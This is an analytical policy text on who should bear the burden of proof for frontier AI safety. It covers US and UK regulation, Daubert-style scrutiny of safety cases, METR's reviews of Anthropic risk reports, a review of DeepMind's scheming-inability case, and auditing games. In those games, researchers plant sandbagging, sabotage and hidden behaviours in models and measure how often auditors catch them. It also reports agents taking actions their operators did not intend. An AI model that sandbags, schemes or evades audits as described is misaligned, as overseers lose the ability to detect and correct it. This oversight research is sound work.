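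The ban may work better against developers that give different accounts to different audiences. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, tells companies to keep their voluntary commitments consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. An official who cannot repeat a developer's tests can still compare two documents and notice that only one mentions a failed test.

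New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even with the ban, the state would probably have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable.

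### Federal testing agreements

The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with developers. A centre within the Commerce Department tests major developers' models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

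In practice the government may have more influence than that. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A developer that hopes for government contracts, or fears the White House's displeasure, may wait for a favourable review. But the administration has not released the testing framework it finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, what the testers look for or what happens if they find a problem.

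The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence a review whose rules are secret, an approval or rejection is weak evidence of how strong the developer's argument is.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. If a developer had complied, AISI could not have examined its new model during that time, however weak the model's safety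 case was.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The government has no legal power to demand access to models, and nobody has to verify developers' claims independently. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, and no regulator can restrict or halt a deployment. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

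Britain would have to close several of these gaps together, because AISI would remain an adviser if it had access but couldn't stop a release, and officials who could stop one without having access would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to show them. The committee also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but if the regulator could enforce it only after something had gone wrong, it would still be unclear who has to prove what before release.

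Ministers have moved away from legislation. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release mandatory, and Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it would bring forward an AI bill. By September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised the committee only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so if Britain legislated alone, it might lose access to their models, including those it needs for its own defence. The day before, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service had called for developers to let independent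 researchers examine models before release.

Reynolds's argument has some merit because Britain is a fairly small market. But developers sell their models in the European Union despite its much larger fines, although the EU does not make them wait for approval. Britain can also lose access under a voluntary arrangement, as the September episode shows. A British law could not have made American companies defy the White House, but it could have barred them from selling the untested models in Britain.

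The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, would prefer an international agreement. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham hopes for an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but until then developers can refuse such checks.

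In a letter to Burnham quoted in Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, AISI's leaders said there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If they are right, the burden of proof could matter a great deal. A regulator might have to stop every much more capable model if developers must prove safety, but might be unable to stop any if it must prove danger itself.

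### How American courts review an agency's science

If Congress gave a federal agency the power to block a model's release, *Daubert* would not bind that agency. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern courts, whereas agencies can generally consider any relevant evidence and decide how much weight to give it. In an agency's formal hearings, the party asking for an order has the burden of proof unless another law says otherwise. A company applying for a licence would therefore have the burden, and so would an agency trying to take a model off the market.

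In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court considered an expert who kept her data private. A former construction worker had applied for disability benefits, and a job-market expert testified that the economy had 360,000 jobs he could still do. She said her figures came partly from her own surveys, but she would not hand them over because they were in confidential client files. The Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically make her testimony too weak to support the agency's decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that such a refusal can still count against an expert's credibility and may sometimes be a good reason to reject her testimony. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the agency had relied on little more than the expert's word.

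Benefits hearings are deliberately informal, so *Biestek* may not apply to a decision about a frontier model. But the ruling suggests that American courts would not require an AI agency to be sceptical of private data. If the agency relied largely on the developer's unpublished records to approve the model in the running example, a court might well uphold the approval.

Courts normally ask whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and reasonably explained its decision, not whether it reached the right answer. They are especially deferential when an agency makes predictions about uncertain science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once sealed in a permanent repository. No such repository existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Court accepted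 it because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. In 2025 the Court repeated that judges should defer to agencies' scientific predictions.

Deference has limits when the law makes the agency prove that a risk exists. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out an agency's rule that would have cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Most of the evidence of harm came from much higher exposures. Under the lead opinion, the agency first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk, although it could use cautious assumptions. The agency adopted the same limit in 1987, this time with detailed risk estimates. Workers spent those seven years under the weaker limit because the agency had the burden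 of proof.

Congress should therefore state clearly in any AI law who bears the burden of proof. In 2024, the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so courts now decide what those laws mean. If an AI law were unclear, a developer that lost before the agency would have a strong incentive to argue that the agency should have had the burden.

### Should courts apply Daubert to agencies?

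Some lawyers think this deference lets agencies regulate on poor science. In *"Regulatory Daubert"* (2003), Alan Raul and Julie Dwyer proposed that judges reviewing an agency's decision apply the principles of *Daubert* to the science behind it. They argued that courts already have this authority, because they can overturn arbitrary decisions, and that a decade of screening expert witnesses had prepared judges for the work. They also expected that agencies would do better research knowing that a court would examine it closely.

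Thomas McGarity, a professor of administrative law, opposed the idea in a paper published alongside theirs. He argued that a regulator has to act before the science is complete, and often makes a policy choice when it decides how to treat uncertainty. A company that wanted to block a rule could pick out some flaw in each of the agency's studies, although scientists would judge the evidence as a whole.

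Excluding studies one at a time can discard evidence that is strong in combination. Suppose officials put the chance that a type of model is dangerous at 10%, and five independent studies each find a warning sign that is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real. One study raises the probability only to 18%, so a judge might call each study inconclusive and exclude them all. Together, they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to 78%. This calculation assumes the studies are independent, and five tests that share a faulty grader may provide little more evidence than one. Raul and Dwyer are right that someone should check for such shared flaws, but excluding each study separately is a poor way to do it.

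Who benefits from stricter review again depends on the burden of proof. Most of the rules McGarity wanted to protect came from agencies that had to justify their own restrictions, so stricter review would have helped the companies that opposed those rules. Under an AI licensing law, the same strictness would mostly hurt developers. Advocates of cautious regulation can consistently favour tougher standards for safety claims than for warnings if a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. But if a regulator acted on every warning, companies could easily delay their competitors' models.

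### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs federal agencies to rely on science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, falsifiable, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. These requirements overlap heavily with the Daubert criteria. Agencies must generally publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings. They should rely on very unlikely, overly precautionary scenarios only when the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant.

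Few scientists object to those qualities in general, but thousands signed an open letter against the order, partly because it puts political appointees in charge of enforcement. Those appointees could demand perfect evidence as a reason to discard research that supports a rule they dislike.

An AI regulator could arrange for outside researchers to check a developer's private records in confidence, as has been done in air pollution research. A Harvard study in 1993 found that people in cities with more fine particles in the air died earlier. The researchers had promised to keep participants' medical information private, and critics said that the EPA should not rely on data the public could not see. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by both the EPA and the car industry, arranged for an outside team to reanalyse the original data in confidence, and in 2000 the team confirmed the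 main findings. In January 2021 the EPA still adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not public, but a court struck it down within weeks.

Strict demands for reproducible evidence could be a particular problem with AI, because some of the best warnings come from single incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases from the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. An agent may act differently if given the same task again, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. If the regulator then tried to restrict the new version, the developer could object that nobody had reproduced the incident.

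## What have outside reviewers found in developers' safety arguments?

Most regulators cannot yet demand a developer's evidence, so the closest scrutiny has come from reviewers to whom developers voluntarily gave access. The nonprofit evaluator METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low, but it sometimes found Anthropic's reasons much too weak to support that conclusion. In April 2026, six other researchers reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case using little more than the published paper, and found key terms undefined and a central premise unsupported.

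### The first two reviews

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the same would hold for future models within a stated scope. METR evaluated the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview staff. METR agreed with the assessment and said it had never had so much access in an evaluation.

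METR saw both drafts, so unlike readers of the public version, it could judge whether the missing passages changed the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) again drew on an unredacted text, this time about Claude Opus 4.6, which included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

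METR thought Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly and accepted its conclusion, partly because of the model's record in public use. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR's main doubts were that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. METR reviewed the February version and the revised March version separately, so readers can see what Anthropic changed.

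### A survey of sixteen employees

The review of May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The company concentrated on AI research, the field it knows best, where a model that could do the work by itself might speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

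METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest probability employees could choose in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

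Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or thought less of the model's abilities on reflection. Its risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but it had still counted a missing answer as a "no". METR more accurately reported that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% and one did not answer.

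METR's original review raised a statement by Anthropic as a significant issue. Anthropic was expected to correct the statement, so METR also wrote an updated review without that criticism. It recommends that people read the original.

The follow-up had another weakness, which METR rated as minor. Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. It would not have caught anyone who misread the question and ticked "unlikely", so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

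The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees read that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk tier, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

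Two other objections needed no private evidence. The first was that Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for every other field without arguing for it, though METR thought this was probably right. The second was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI progress could still accelerate enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

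METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The private material helped but was not enough on its own, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

A regulator deciding before release would have had only the survey, any other information it could get from the company, and the results of any tests it ran itself. If it approved the model anyway because the conclusion seemed likely to be true, Anthropic would have had little reason to design a better survey for the next model, which might be able to replace a researcher.

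METR's severity ratings need careful reading for the same reason. METR rated a flaw "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and none of the flaws here received that rating. But METR would have rated some of them critical if outside evidence had not made up for them. A reader who saw only "no critical issues" could easily think the argument was sound.

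### How close to two?

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, each covering a different section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the result by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

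METR had far better access for the other review, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, explains the test in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

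- its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research;
- the increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

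Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and reasonable ways of measuring the acceleration differ by far more than that. Anthropic reported only which side of the threshold it thought it was on, leaving out the most useful information for anyone relying on the threshold as a warning. A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to report the estimate and its range, whichever side of the threshold they believe they are on.

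By November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. In its stock market filing, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the public version of METR's findings, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. The dispute is partly about the baseline, because a company that improved unusually slowly before late 2025 would seem to have accelerated more since then.

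### The evidence METR could not publish

METR published its broader findings on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

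Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

The evidence that METR could publish is less precise than that conclusion, and it comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method give anything from 1.1, which would mean the pace of progress hardly changed, to 2.9, which would mean it almost tripled. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

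METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative. The public version omits estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, analysis of possible bottlenecks, forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

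That judgement deserves some weight, since METR explained its methods and listed ways it could be wrong. But METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. Another team with the same files might have reached a different number, and nobody outside the company can find out whether it would have.

Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse. The redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut.

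The reason for the redactions is less convincing when the reader is a public body that could keep the material secret. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted document, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

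Parliamentary committees and reviewers can both leak confidential information. METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Security is a good reason to limit the number of readers, but it does not justify having only one. A second team could read the same files under the same restrictions, as happened with the Harvard air pollution data, and report whether it reached the same conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any public account, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

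### Reviewing DeepMind's case from the outside

The Google DeepMind safety case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. It had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, as its results on stand-in tasks showed.

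*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on this argument, roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers used public documents. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests.

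The reviewers' most basic complaint was that DeepMind never defined "severe harm". In other work, the company had described it as harm that significantly affects humanity, and said that society should decide which harms count. The reviewers argued that until society agrees, the developer has to say what its own claim covers. They had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

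Other terms were just as unclear. DeepMind did not say whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", but that could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether anyone had used the document to decide on a release or whether it was only a research exercise.

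The reviewers then challenged the first step of the argument with counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. In each case, someone with access to an important system made one change, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

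The Knight Capital example is weakened by the size of the loss, which was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both disasters were also accidents. A model trying to cause one deliberately would have to know which change would do the damage, so neither example shows that situational awareness is unnecessary. DeepMind could also answer that its own controls are better than those companies' were, but it had not described them in enough detail to support that claim. The CrowdStrike outage is still enough to show that severe harm does not always require exceptional stealth.

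The evidence for this step was also weak. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its support "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing by analogy with human employees, with no threat modelling or examples. DeepMind cited an expert consensus for its claim that a model would need situational awareness, but its two sources supported only the weaker claim that such awareness matters for safety.

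The reviewers also pointed out that the safety case could stop being valid without anyone noticing. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but DeepMind is working to increase that ability because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

These findings mainly weaken DeepMind's claim about what a model would need to cause severe harm, because a model that fails every stealth test may still be able to cause harm that needs no stealth. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme.

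### What did access add?

METR's assessment in late 2026 took about six person-months, by a rough calculation from its staffing, and the DeepMind review took four, so effort alone does not explain why their findings differed so much. The reviews also covered different companies and claims, so they cannot be compared exactly. Still, the reviewers of DeepMind's case found missing definitions, unsupported premises and counterexamples, all of which a careful reader can find in a published argument. METR made the same sort of criticism when it objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation.

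Reviewers with inside access found places where a public summary differed from the evidence behind it. Anthropic had already published that five employees first gave other answers, so an outsider could have been suspicious of the survey. But only someone who could question the company would have learned that one of the five never answered. Only someone with both versions of the August report could see that Anthropic was less sure in private that it was below the threshold.

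A regulator should therefore publish safety cases as fully as it can and also send someone to compare them with the developer's records. Publication costs almost nothing and lets many more critics check the logic, so the people with access to the records can concentrate on the evidence.

Even reviewers with deep access mostly read documents. For the November assessment, METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Hands-on testing can expose problems that documents do not. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found new vulnerabilities.

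Outside reviews can also be slow. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. A review that slow can correct the next safety case, but it cannot inform the decision to release a model unless the developer waits for it.

### Who pays, and who can stop publication?

METR relies on donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Money is therefore not METR's most obvious conflict of interest.

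METR depends on developers for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Staff may also move between reviewers and developers. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure helps readers, but such conflicts will keep arising because the field is small.

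The company's control over the text varied a good deal between METR's projects in 2026.

| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's rights over the text | How it used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, May | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, written answers | Redact, or veto publication | No redactions |
| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit | METR signed off on the final text |
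| Review, October | The internal risk report | Redact, or veto publication | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment and review, November | Extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence from the assessment |

METR (2026) published the September summary under an unpaid agreement, and the same text appeared in Anthropic's system card. The summary is the least independent of the four because Anthropic could edit METR's wording as well as remove secrets.

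Reviewers who know that a company can veto publication may soften their criticism in advance, and the public never learns about a review that the company did block. In May METR said that in future it wanted to let companies redact reviews but not block them. By November it had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were better, but the public saw less of the evidence because METR had gained access to much more sensitive material.

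Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A developer's control over which questions reviewers examine matters as much as its control over the text of their reports. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. A regulator should ask every outside reviewer what they requested but did not get.

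Because the terms of these reviews vary so much, readers learn very little from the words "externally reviewed." *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such reviews. They range from examining particular systems for a limited time to verifying the company's claims continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. METR's reviews belong near the bottom of this scale because they were temporary and relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to provide. The DeepMind review would hardly count as an audit, since the proposal requires deep access to non-public information, yet its reviewers found a serious flaw in the argument.

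An assurance level therefore describes how hard it would be for a developer to mislead the auditor, not how good the safety argument is. A regulator could use the levels to set a minimum, for example by refusing to count an outside review in the developer's favour if the developer could veto it. The regulator would also have to read the findings. In May, Anthropic could truthfully have said that an independent reviewer with access to private evidence agreed with its conclusion, without mentioning that the reviewer thought the company's own evidence was inadequate.

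## How would the Daubert criteria work on a frontier safety case?

Nobody seems to have proposed that a regulator use the Daubert criteria to judge safety cases for frontier models. The nearest proposals concern other decisions. Raul and Dwyer's proposal is about courts reviewing an agency's science. In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026), Afroze examines the use of the criteria on AI evidence in criminal trials, such as facial recognition matches, and finds several of them hard to apply. There is no practice to report for safety cases, so how the criteria would work on one has to be worked out by analysis.

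Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, accepts that *Daubert* improved expert evidence in lawsuits over toxic substances, but doubts that it would improve agencies' science. One of his reasons is that courts are probably no better than agencies at scientific questions. This objection is much weaker if an agency, rather than a court, applies the criteria to a developer's safety case. The agency can also change any criterion that doesn't suit safety cases.

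The developer in the running example bases its one-in-a-million claim on 1,000 clean test runs, an argument that those runs resemble real use, and unpublished internal data. A regulator could examine this claim using Justice Blackmun's five criteria, the analytical gap from *Joiner*, and Judge Kozinski's question about research done for a lawsuit.

### Testability

The regulator would ask what result would have made the developer withdraw its claim, and how hard anyone looked for that result. The developer has a strong answer to the first question. If the claim is true, 1,000 runs have less than a 0.1% chance of including a severe failure, so a single failure would have all but refuted it. But finding no failures gives the claim very little support, because a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would still have a 37% chance of getting through the runs without one.

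Inability arguments have the same asymmetry. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the sequel to *Declare and Justify*, explains that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, since a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. The claim that a model cannot do something is therefore easy to refute but hard to confirm, and testability alone is far too weak a standard for a regulator to apply to it.

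A developer could meet the criterion on paper by running tests that hardly any model would fail, or by defining severe failure so narrowly that graders almost never record one. The claim that the tests resemble real use is harder to fake if the developer has to make a prediction from it. Suppose 2 in 1,000 test runs end in some common, minor failure, and the developer predicts a similar rate among early users. If the actual rate is 20 in 1,000, the tests did not resemble real use, at least in that respect.

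The testability criterion can be applied to a safety case if it is adapted. The regulator should require the developer to state, before testing, what result would defeat each main claim. After testing, the developer should report how much effort the testers put into finding that result.

### Error rate

For a safety case, the most important error rate is the evaluation's miss rate, which is how often it would pass a dangerous model. The regulator also needs the false alarm rate, which is how often the evaluation flags a safe model. A report of 1,000 clean runs does not give either rate.

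AI researchers can measure both rates much as forensic scientists measured examiners' errors. In an exercise called an auditing game, they train a flaw into some models, mix these with sound ones, give them all to a team that does not know which is which, and count the team's mistakes.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most demanding of these tests, run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models'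 internal activity. It flagged one sandbagger and all three models that weren't sandbagging, and was willing to see only the other sandbagger released.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer made the sandbagger the team had missed perform much better, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. But the team lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger, and still wrongly flagged two sound models. It ran out of time to try the same training on every model and test. Later analysis suggested that doing so would have caught both sandbaggers.

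Anthropic got a much better result on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), its researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and added two sound models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations using a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. A researcher given two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others. A regulator that reads only the summary of an audit could miss such evidence too.

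Other games have tested automated agents alone. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that their agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of models, with 56 that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Its agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

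| Game | Who searched | Planted flaws found | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Agent | 7 of 10 | – |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | People | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | People, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent and one person | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Agent | 35.5% of runs | No sound models |
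| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Agent | 58.0% of runs | No sound models |

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

Most of these samples are tiny. Three misses in ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and even Anthropic's perfect score is compatible with a rate as high as 63%. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models and one team. To show with 95% confidence that an evaluation misses fewer than 30% of flawed models, a team would have to catch nine out of nine, and to show that it misses fewer than 5%, 59 out of 59. The flaws would also have to differ from one another.

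How researchers plant the flaw makes a large difference to how often the agent succeeds. In *AuditBench*, they trained some models on invented documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

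A developer could exploit this to satisfy the criterion on paper. If it tested its audit only on the easiest kind of model, it could truthfully report a miss rate of 13%, even though such audits miss more than three-quarters of the hardest models. It could also leave out the false alarms.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

A miss rate measured on planted flaws applies to real ones only if both are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal workings in ways that researchers can often read, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Investigators in these games also know that somebody has planted a flaw, while auditors of a new model don't know whether it has one. And planted flaws are limited to those that a person could think of.

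But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. The sandbaggers in the British game learned to perform badly by direct training, so their written reasoning contained no plan to sandbag. A model that developed such a plan by itself might write it down where an auditor could read it. However, it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which the planted sandbaggers did not do.

Crude training can distort the result too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from earlier experiments, including some that followed a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", which made auditing harder. One gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. In another set of 19 models with harmless quirks, a common interpretability tool generally worked better on models that had kept more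 of their original abilities. Some training methods made auditing easier by leaving traces that helped to reveal what the researchers had planted. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a flawed model still behaves normally in other ways before using it to judge an auditing method.

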